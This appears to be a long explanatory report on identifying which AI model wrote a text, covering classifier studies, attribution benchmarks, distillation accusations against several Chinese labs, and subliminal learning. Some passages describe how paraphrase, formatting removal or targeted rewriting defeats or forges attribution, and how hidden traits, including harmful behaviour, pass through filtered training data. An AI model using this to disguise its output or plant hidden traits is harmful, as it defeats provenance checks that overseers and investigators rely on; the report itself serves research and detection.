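On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to Caixin Global (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier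 AI Models* reports that they accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its story on the February accusations. Moonshot also did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment for a July article about Kimi K3. These non-replies are neither admissions nor denials. Researchers in Shen's July article saw no evidence that Kimi K3 came from distillation, but the article predates both the September accusations and the stylistic comparison.

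Some of the accusations closely fit the stylistic evidence. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, Anthropic dates one Moonshot campaign to between May and July 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Anthropic also says Zhipu targeted Claude Opus 4.8 for 17 days in June and July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are the two models that all three detectors attributed almost entirely to Claude.

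Alibaba's case fits this account much less well. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, but the shift towards GPT's style first appears in the models released in August and September 2026.

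If the accusations are right, a lab can distil another lab's model extensively without its own model's prose revealing it. This may be because the February campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, whereas the detectors classified stories, news and opinion pieces. Nobody has measured how much style carries over from one kind of task to the other.

### Why a student can still be told from its teacher

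Few students learn from one teacher alone. Suppose that a share λ of a student's training answers comes from the teacher, with distribution p_T, and the rest comes from other sources, with distribution p_O. A student that fitted this mixture perfectly would have the distribution

p_S = λp_T + (1 − λ)p_O,

and its total variation distance from the teacher would be

TV(p_S, p_T) = (1 − λ) × TV(p_O, p_T).

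If the other sources are at a total variation distance of 0.9 from the teacher and supply half of the student's training answers, the student ends up 0.45 from the teacher. The best possible test would then correctly identify which of the two wrote a single answer 72.5% of the time. If the teacher supplied 90% of the answers, the figure would drop to 54.5%. When two students each take the same share λ of their answers from one teacher, the distance between them is also multiplied by 1 − λ, which may be how one popular teacher makes several labs' models more alike. Real students fit their data imperfectly, which adds further differences.

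Modarres and colleagues measured how much real student models differ from their teachers. For each of three student-teacher pairs, they collected answers to about 800 open-ended prompts and trained a simple classifier to tell the two models apart by layout, grammar, wording and meaning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
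| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 99.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |

The Llama student could be told from its teacher with 74.6% accuracy, compared with at most 72.1% for any two of the ordinary Llama models. At 74.6% accuracy, with errors equally common in both directions, about seven independent answers would give odds of 40 to 1 on which model wrote them. In the Mistral pair, layout and length features alone reached 99.3%, so the two models probably differed in something conspicuous, and the result shows little about subtler habits.

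These pairs only loosely resemble one lab copying another's chatbot. Nvidia made the Minitron students by removing parts of the teacher's network and training the rest to match the teacher's token probabilities. Google also used token probabilities to train Gemma 2 2B. Differences in later tuning could also explain some of the separation. Still, the results show that a student derived from a teacher can have its own fingerprint.

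The same may be true of Kimi K3 and Claude. The detectors had to name a lab from memory, without samples of Kimi K3's writing, so their failure doesn't mean the two models' styles are indistinguishable. A classifier trained on texts from both might still tell them apart.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano in a system prompt that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding every output that contained anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

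The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, and it mostly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used a student built on a different one. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)δ, where the matrix J(x) records how the output responds to small changes in each weight. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

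ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ,

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

δᵀ × ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ = η‖J(x)δ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the input is. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also bring its responses about owls closer to the teacher's. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to changes, and nothing guarantees that a step will follow δ. The proof covers only a single small step, while real training takes thousands, so the evidence that the effect occurs in real training comes largely from the experiments.

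Cloud and colleagues studied preferences and harmful behaviour, not prose style, so any effect of subliminal learning on fingerprints is conjecture. It could matter when a company distils a model into another version built from the same weights, because filtering the text might not stop the teacher's habits from passing to the student. Rival labs normally start from different weights, so whatever Kimi K3 may have taken from Claude probably came through the wording and content of the training text, which Moonshot could have rewritten before using it.

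## How a classifier tells which model wrote a text

Researchers usually identify the model behind a text by training a classifier on answers from several candidate models. Nearly all the results below are for closed-set attribution, where the classifier can only assign a text to one of those candidates.

### Early attribution work

Researchers were working out which model wrote a text before ChatGPT existed. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (2020), Uchendu, Le and colleagues gave eight text generators, including GPT-2, the headlines of about a thousand news articles, then tried to tell the generated articles from one another and from the originals. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used features such as readability, sentence length and comma frequency, and reached an average F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines how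 many of a source's texts a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that source, and a perfect score is 1. Some generators were easy to spot because they wrote badly, including one that averaged over 100 words per sentence.

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, compared different versions and settings of one news generator, Grover. Their classifiers identified which of three top-p values (0.95, 0.85 or 0.75) was used for about 70% of articles, but which of three model sizes for only about 44%. Guessing would give 33% in either case. Classifiers that ignored word order did about as well as those that used it, so most of the evidence was in the choice of words.

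McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, also used simple features, namely short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech. Their classifier had an average F1 of 0.91 when distinguishing between texts by ChatGPT, Claude and people. LLaMA models of different sizes used parts of speech in similar proportions, which suggested that models in the same family often share a fingerprint. Tuning a model for chat changed these proportions.

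### How Sun and colleagues built their classifier

Sun and colleagues gave every model the same prompts so that the classifier could not identify a model from the topic of its answers. They collected 11,000 answers per model, using 10,000 to train the classifier and 1,000 to test it. The chat models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also tested four small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) and their base versions, which continued passages of web text.

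The classifier reads the first 512 tokens of an answer. LLM2vec, an embedding model, turns each token into a vector, and the classifier averages these into a single vector h. A final layer holds a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each candidate model k, and computes the probability that k wrote the answer:

pₖ = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ).

The classifier names the candidate with the highest probability. Training adjusts both the final layer and the embedding model to reduce −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the true source, so the embedding h comes to represent whatever separates the candidates. Most similarity scores use embeddings that were not trained to separate the candidates.

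| Candidates | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 20% | 97.1% |
| Four instruction-tuned models | 25% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of the same four | 25% | 87.3% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7B to 72B) | 25% | 59.8% |
| Five temperatures (0 to 1) | 20% | 37.9% |
| Two sampling methods, same model | 50% | 50.0–59.6% |

These models date from 2024, and their successors may write differently. People are much less accurate than the classifier. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models.

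The classifier's accuracy did not depend much on the kind of prompt. Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier on answers to each of four prompt collections, then tested it on the other three. The classifiers told the four instruction-tuned models apart with accuracy between 88.3% and 99.1%.

### Which features identify a model

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. The table therefore shows how much identifying information remains after each change. A classifier trained only on unaltered answers might do much worse on altered ones.

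| What the classifier saw | Chat models | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, no punctuation or layout | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Layout only, every passage replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
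| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

A classifier can identify the model largely from word choice, since its accuracy was still 88.9% after the words were shuffled. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

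A classifier can also identify many chat models from layout alone. ChatGPT tended to use headings and bold the key points in its numbered lists, while Claude tended to use plain lists. Base models seldom format their text, so layout is little help in identifying them.

A classifier can usually identify the model even without layout. When Sun and colleagues told the four instruction-tuned models to answer in plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. The signals overlap so much that when one is removed, the classifier can still use many others.

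Using only the first token, the classifier was about 50% accurate both among the chat models and among the instruction-tuned ones. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that stock openings depend much more on the model than on the question. Accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens.

The paraphrase and translation tests don't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that meaning matters more than exact wording, because a paraphrase or translation can preserve the original's length, layout and order of points. A one-paragraph summary removes most of those features and much of the detail, and it lowered accuracy among the chat models by 39 percentage points, to 58.1%. The accuracy that remains is better evidence that the models' texts differ in content.

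Newer models have distinctive habits too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that all three of their strongest detectors, which were language models, linked GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the last item of a list, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around dashes.

Models can also share a general pattern and differ in its details. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that token frequencies in the outputs of six frontier models closely follow the same type of curve,

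f(r) = C / (r + q)ˢ,

where f(r) is the frequency of the r-th most common token and C, q and s are constants. A larger q makes the curve flatter among the most common tokens. The fitted values of q ranged from 1.63 to 3.69 across the models, with standard errors of 0.10 or less, so the models remained distinguishable. Fitting such a curve takes a large sample of text, which makes it less useful for a single short answer.

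### A newer test with eight families

Modarres and colleagues published a test of newer models in October 2026, using one from each of eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model answered 799 open-ended prompts once. All answers to a given prompt went into the same set, either training or test, so the classifier was never tested on a prompt it had seen in training.

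The researchers used logistic regression, which applies the same formula as Sun and colleagues' final layer but to a fixed list of measurements. They tried four kinds of measurement, first separately and then together. Behavioural features include counts of words, headings, list items and punctuation marks. Stylometric features, such as the share of pronouns, describe grammar and range of vocabulary. Lexical features record which words, word pairs and short character sequences appear. Semantic features are the numbers in the answer's embedding.

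| Text | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answer | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| First and last words cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase of the raw answer | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
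| Full paraphrase, then all the removals | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Behavioural features lost most of their value once formatting and punctuation were removed, while lexical features lost the least. On raw text, combining all four feature groups improved on lexical features alone by only 1.3 points, another sign that the signals overlap. Even after a full paraphrase and every removal, the classifier was right 55.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

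The semantic features capture some style as well as meaning. A classifier using them fell from 66.0% to 50.9% accuracy when the researchers cut the ends of the answers and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, although most of the wording stayed the same. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings retain some style. A cosine score may barely reflect these traces because it combines every number in the vector, whereas a classifier can give more weight to the few numbers that differ between models.

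An embedding mostly records the topic, which all the answers to a prompt share. To remove it, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to each prompt and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding. This raised accuracy with embeddings alone from 66.0% to 83.8%. An investigator with only a single anonymous text can't compute this average, but one who also knew the prompt could approximate it by giving the prompt to every candidate model.

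Fingerprints are much weaker when the task leaves a model little freedom. Modarres and colleagues compared five kinds of task in one set of 200 prompts, using a classifier trained on their other prompts. Accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations, but only 39.4% for combining supplied notes and 35.9% for rewriting a supplied passage. This matters because people often use chatbots to polish text they have already written.

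The classifier is also more accurate on longer texts. In a test on answers of at least 400 words, after the full paraphrase and all the removals, it was right about 50% of the time when given the whole answer, about 27% when given 50 words from the end, and about 22% when given 50 words from the start or middle. The start was probably no more useful than the middle because the paraphrase and the removals had taken out the stock openings.

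Classifiers could also identify the models from their answers to translated prompts. When trained and tested on the same language, they were 86.4% accurate in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another averaged only 33.4%; these left out lexical features, which depend on the script. Many of a model's habits are therefore specific to a language.

### Why the headline accuracies differ

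Sun and colleagues' experiment with chat models and Modarres and colleagues' experiment with model families differ in several ways besides their dates, so the gap between their results (97.1% and 81.4%) is not evidence that models have converged since 2024.

The choice of classifier probably explains most of the gap. Sun and colleagues' logistic regression on words and word pairs was only 85.5% accurate at telling their five chat models apart. Fine-tuned older embedding models reached 90.5% to 92.1%.

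Modarres and colleagues also had far less training data, about 640 answers per model instead of 10,000. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising until they had about 10,000 answers per model. With 10 training examples, accuracy was 40.3% among the instruction-tuned models.

The candidates and prompts differed too. A classifier has more chances to err with eight candidates than with five, and two of the eight, Gemma and Gemini, both come from Google. A tenth of the prompts asked the models to rewrite text or combine notes, the two tasks on which attribution largely failed.

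A simple classifier can score as high as Sun and colleagues' under suitable conditions. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 5,028 answers to questions about gifts, company reputations and leading brands. The answers came from five services: GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. Logistic regression on short character sequences identified the service 97.8% of the time. Hiding brand names and other capitalised words lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and 24 statistics that mostly described formatting were enough alone to reach 95.8%. The form of an answer was therefore enough to identify the service.

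Part of such a score may come from how the researcher collected the answers. In one part of Żatuchin's data, a limit on output length had cut off 83% of Gemini's answers mid-sentence. A classifier could have learned to recognise this, so Żatuchin used only the first 800 characters of every answer. Another part of the data came from a different collection script, with web search on and many prompts that asked for sources. When Żatuchin trained the classifier without that part and then tested it there, it recognised all 120 of Perplexity's answers but none of Grok's 120. The Grok version may also have changed, so the test can't show whether the failure came from the new version or the different collection method.

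An accuracy figure applies only to a particular classifier, set of candidates and way of collecting text. To find out whether models are becoming harder to tell apart, researchers would have to hold these constant and compare models from different years.

### Families, siblings and settings

Accuracies are hard to compare when the number of candidates differs, so the table converts them into the number of independent texts needed for odds of 40 to 1 over any one other candidate. The conversion again assumes that the classifier's errors are spread evenly and that the investigator knows only which model the classifier named for each text.

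| Comparison | Accuracy | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models (Sun and colleagues) | 97.1% | 1 |
| Eight families (Modarres and colleagues) | 81.4% | 2 |
| Mistral Small 3 and 3.2 | 94.4% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% | 5 |
| Two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7% | 16 |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 62.3% | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 61.4% | 35 |
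| Always taking the likeliest token, or sampling at random | 59.6% | 50 |

One or two texts are usually enough to identify a model's family, but telling apart models from the same family usually takes more. For the six pairs of Llama models that Modarres and colleagues tested, accuracy ranged from 61.4%, which corresponds to 35 texts, to 72.1%, which corresponds to 9. Some models from the same family are easy to tell apart, such as the two Mistral models, and so are some student models and their teachers.

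Accuracy also falls as the identification gets more specific when a detector isn't given a list of candidate models. The best detector in Desai and colleagues' study identified the right lab for 59.9% of texts, the right model family for 41.0%, and the exact model for only 10.7%.

Modarres and colleagues also examined much smaller differences, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a compact change ΔW to add to them. The adapted model then has the weights

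W₀ + αΔW,

where α sets the strength of the change. The researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to mathematics problems, varied α from 0.05 to 1, and had every version answer the same 799 general prompts. Using lexical features, a classifier could tell the adapted versions from the original with an average accuracy of 60.2% for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. Training on mathematics had therefore slightly changed how the models wrote about other things. Telling each version from the one with the next lower strength was much harder, at 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%.

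Sampling settings can leave even less of a trace. Sun and colleagues' classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing ordinary random sampling from top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens. Tay and colleagues, however, found Grover's sampling settings easier to recognise than its size. One likely reason for the difference is that post-training concentrates a chat model's probability on a few tokens. If one token has a probability of 97%, top-p values of 0.95 and 0.75 both leave only that token, so the setting has no effect there. A news generator without post-training, such as Grover, often spreads its probability over many words, so the lower top-p value excludes many rarer words that the higher one would allow, and a classifier can detect their absence. Tay and colleagues also had about 70,000 training articles for each setting, enough to reveal faint differences.

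## Attribution of new versions, unlisted models and edited text

In closed-set tests, the true source is always on the list of candidates, and the classifier has been trained on text that the same version of that model wrote in answer to similar prompts. Investigators rarely have these advantages in real cases, so accuracy is likely to be lower than the 97% that Sun and colleagues reported or the 81% that Modarres and colleagues reported.

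Companies replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a classifier trained in August would have had no examples from the last two. The topic, genre, operator's instructions and preceding conversation also vary from case to case.

A closed-set classifier cannot be right if a text's true source is missing from its list of candidates. Sun and colleagues' classifier assigns every text to a listed model because its formula makes the candidates' probabilities add up to one. If 30% of the texts came from unlisted models and the classifier correctly identified the source of 97% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 68%.

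### How ATLAS works

In *Who's Behind the Text?* (October 2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues introduced ATLAS, a method for recognising new versions of known model families. ATLAS learns to predict how each family writes, then assigns a text to the family whose predictions fit it best. An ordinary classifier learns whatever differences best separate the candidates in its training data, and some of those may be specific to one version or topic.

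The starting point is Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights W stay fixed. For each family k, ATLAS learns a compact adjustment of the LoRA type, so the adjusted weights are

W_k = W + B_k A.

All families share A, but each has its own B_k and its own learned vector at the start of the text. Training makes each family's texts more probable under that family's weights, but doesn't directly reward telling the families apart.

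To attribute a new text, ATLAS calculates the probability of each token under every family's weights. It could simply multiply these probabilities and choose the family with the highest product, but then a single odd token could decide the result. ATLAS therefore limits the influence of each token. If p_k is the token's probability under family k, that family's score for the token is

r_k = Π min(p_k / p_j, 1),

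where the product runs over every other family j. The score is 1 if no other family gives the token a higher probability, and it approaches 0 if another family gives it a much higher one. ATLAS also computes softer versions of the score by raising it to the powers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. It averages all four versions over the whole text and names the family with the highest average.

Suppose a text has ten tokens and two candidate families. Nine tokens are twice as likely under family A, and the tenth is 1,000 times as likely under family B. Multiplying the probabilities favours B by 1,000 to 512, or about 2 to 1, because of that one token. The limited scores average 0.92 for A and 0.77 for B, so ATLAS chooses A. Limiting the scores helps when a new version uses an unusual word that its predecessors avoided. In a test with 10,000 training texts per family, it raised accuracy on new versions from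 78.2% to 82.8%.

### New versions and new topics

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, MAABench, with four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained on about 30,000 texts from the oldest version in each family, covering news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. For GPT, they trained on GPT-5 and tested on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. To test on new topics, they used patent abstracts and forum questions, which the models wrote under a different system prompt. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time.

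| What changed after training | Sun and colleagues' classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Topic and system prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Model version | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Topic, system prompt and version | 65.3% | 74.3% |

When both the topic and the version changed, ATLAS was right 74.27% of the time, 9 points above the best of nine earlier methods, Sun and colleagues' classifier. Both were nearly perfect in the closed-set test, where neither changed, so that test did not reveal the gap between them or how far their accuracy would fall.

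New versions reduced accuracy much more than new topics did, and accuracy fell further for later releases. More text from the old versions would not have solved the problem. With 1,000 training texts per family, ATLAS reached 80.1% accuracy on new versions, higher than any earlier method reached with 30,000, but using all 30,000 raised its accuracy only to about 84%.

The errors were also uneven. When both the topics and the model versions were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. The benchmark has equal numbers of texts from each family, so an answer of "Claude" would have been right at most 57% of the time, even if ATLAS had recognised every Claude text. An investigator who relied on the average accuracy of 74% would therefore trust that answer too much.

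MAABench makes attribution harder by using texts of only 90 to 220 words, with no lists or headings. Attribution may be easier on ordinary chatbot answers, where layout often helps identify the model.

### Models missing from the list

Researchers usually allow for the answer "none of these" by rejecting any text whose match to every known source falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more texts by unlisted models but also more by listed ones, so some errors remain at any threshold unless the two groups' scores don't overlap.

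ATLAS chooses from a fixed list, but a side experiment by Ko and colleagues shows how a rule for rejecting unlisted sources can fail. They trained a version on GPT, Claude and Gemini alone and recorded how often the original Qwen model predicted a text at least as well as any of the three families' adjusted weights did. This happened for 68.2% of texts by Falcon3 7B and 74.6% of texts by Granite 3.0 8B, two small unlisted models, but for at most 0.4% of texts by each of seven recent unlisted models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. The researchers used this measure to study how closely models resemble one another. If it had been used as a rejection rule, almost all of the seven models' texts would have been attributed to GPT, Claude or Gemini. Resemblances among the newest models, whatever their cause, thus make unlisted sources harder to detect.

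*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rejection on very long texts. Its dataset, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 books averaging 49,000 words, written by ten models including GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6. Each model wrote an outline, then produced the book in segments, keeping a running summary and using excerpts from human books as examples. The researchers removed the first and last 1,500 tokens of each book because they might contain a title or other giveaway.

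They also developed a method called TRACE. It runs a small language model, GPT-2, on the book and calculates the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction of what comes next at every token. TRACE plots each token's entropy against the next token's and turns the points into a density map. It then finds the most similar map among books by known models and rejects the match if the similarity is too low.

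To test rejection, Shetty and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained on the other nine, and counted rejecting the left-out model's text as correct. The table gives F1 scores with 10 to 35 training books per model. All the methods use a rejection threshold throughout, because an investigator wouldn't know in advance whether the source was listed.

| Method | Known model, familiar genres | Known model, new genres | Unlisted model |
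|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams (short sequences from the text) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| BERT-AA (a fine-tuned neural network) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| DeTeCtive (a network trained to group texts by source) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, best version for unlisted models | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The n-gram method did almost as well on new genres as on familiar ones, but it was poor at recognising that a book came from an unlisted model, even with tens of thousands of words to analyse. TRACE scored highest on unlisted models, but its lead over DeTeCtive is uncertain because both scores varied by about 0.2 between random splits of the data. With only three to five training books per model, scores on known models and familiar genres dropped to 0.40 for the n-gram method and 0.60 for this version of TRACE.

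When the source model was not among the candidates, several methods tended to choose a model from the same family. BERT-AA and DeTeCtive scored higher when the researchers counted such answers as correct, for example GPT-5.1 for a book by GPT-4.1. A wrong answer can therefore still be useful evidence of the source's family.

TRACE also rejected every book in a sample by ten human authors, while DeTeCtive scored only 0.16. The sample came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, so contemporary authors might be harder to reject. Adapting TRACE to texts of fewer than about 10,000 tokens remains an unsolved problem, which limits its usefulness because few disputed texts are that long.

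### Asking a model to name the source

A general-purpose model can attempt attribution without a training set or a list of models. In a December 2026 study, Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 English texts from 34 models released by 11 labs between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model received the same 75 prompts, 25 each for short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The news prompts gave the topic and length of real articles published in October 2026.

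Five models then acted as detectors. Each received a single text and had to name the lab, family and version as precisely as it could, without web access or writing samples. It listed its evidence, with quotations, before answering. The table shows how often each detector was right about the lab, the family (such as Claude Opus) and the exact model (such as Claude Opus 5.5). The first two columns split the lab results between the three largest labs (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and the other eight.

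| Detector | Lab, three largest | Lab, other eight | Lab, all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

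Fable 5.2 got the lab wrong for only two of the 973 texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This is strong evidence that the three labs' styles remain separable in long prose, even though their models' answers are often similar. The evidence is weaker for short texts, since only 29 of the 973 had fewer than 500 words.

The 99.8% is the chance that Fable 5.2 names the right lab when one of the three wrote the text. An investigator needs the chance that a given answer is right. That chance was much lower in this test because Fable 5.2 also attributed about half of the other eight labs' texts to Anthropic or OpenAI. Its "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" answers combined were right 44% of the time. It named one of the other eight labs less often, but was right 79% of the time when it did.

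These percentages depend on the mix of texts. Models from the other eight labs wrote 62% of this collection, but their share of the text investigators encounter may be quite different. If they wrote 10% of that text and models from Anthropic and OpenAI together wrote 60%, an answer of "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" would be right about 92% of the time at the same error rates.

The detectors were not generally better at identifying their own lab's writing. The two Claude models and Gemini 4 Argon were slightly less accurate on their own labs' texts than on those of the other two large labs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never recognised a DeepSeek text. GPT-6.1 Sol was most accurate on OpenAI's texts, but mainly because it named OpenAI as the source of 71% of the collection.

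### Why the detectors miss exact versions

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Its overall accuracy of 10.7% implies about 24% for the seven models released in the second half of 2025. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from the three oldest models and for none of the texts from 2026 models. The detectors usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

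Desai and colleagues link this pattern to how long each model has been public. Without samples to compare, a detector relies on its training, and it can only have learned a version's habits if its training data included enough text identified as that version's. People take time to publish such text. A new model often keeps enough of its predecessors' style for a detector to recognise the lab, but the detector then attributes the text to the predecessor that was in its training data.

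Knowledge cutoffs explain only part of the failure. Kimi K2.5 came out five months before Fable 5.2's cutoff, and Fable 5.2 usually attributed its texts to Moonshot, but not to Kimi K2.5. The similarity between successive versions could contribute, but this test cannot measure it. Modarres and colleagues' classifier could usually tell Mistral Small 3 from 3.2 when it had examples of both, so a version that a detector can't name from memory may still have a recognisable fingerprint.

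The investigator supplies no list of candidate models, but the detector can identify only models included in its training, so this approach is not fully open-set.

### Other languages

The same 34 models also wrote opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish, from five prompts in each language. Desai and colleagues report results for Opus 5.5 only.

| Result for Opus 5.5 | English | Seven other languages |
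|---|---|---|
| Lab, all texts | 49.1% | 47.4% |
| Lab, three largest | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Lab, other eight | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Family | 32.0% | 27.9% |
| Exact model | 5.2% | 2.0% |

Opus 5.5 recognised the three largest labs in at least 96.9% of cases in every language. For the other eight labs, its accuracy ranged from 7.6% in Hindi to 22.9% in Bulgarian. Five prompts per language are too few to show which languages are harder.

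Modarres and colleagues trained their classifiers on text in one language, and the classifiers did much worse when tested on another. Opus 5.5, by contrast, had probably been trained on chatbot text in many languages. It also had longer texts and could use any clue in them. Neither study tested languages with little written text online, where a detector would have had less training data.

### Text that people and models wrote together

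Attribution is much less reliable when a model has revised or continued a person's text. Ko and colleagues tested this with OpenTuringBench, an earlier benchmark of news articles by seven small open models. ATLAS identified the source of 99.8% of the ordinary machine-written articles, but only 41.9% of the revised or continued ones. The best earlier method reached 32.4%, and guessing would give 14.3%.

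ATLAS was still 98.8% accurate when each model rewrote its own earlier articles, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop. The more likely cause is the human wording that remained, which provides no evidence about the model and may resemble another model's habits. The 41.9% figure also combines revisions with continuations. Continuations should be easier to attribute because they contain whole passages in the model's own words, but the figure doesn't show whether they were.

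Text that a model has only lightly edited may contain almost nothing to attribute. Desai and colleagues describe one set of human documents in which AI editing changed a median of 2% of the words. In a 1,000-word essay, that would be 20 words, and the investigator wouldn't know which ones.

An investigator may also fail to notice that a model was involved. In a separate test of whether AI had written a document's prose, Opus 5.5 recognised 98.6% of documents whose ideas and wording both came from a model, but 82.4% of those in which a model had written, rewritten or polished a person's ideas.

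Naming a single author is wrong for a text with several writers. A more useful method would identify which passages came from a model and then attribute those. Ko and colleagues leave this task to future work, and GhostWriteBench doesn't cover it because each of its books has only one author.

Deliberate editing is another risk. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) that targeted rewriting can make one model's text look like another's.

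## How a served model is identified by questioning it

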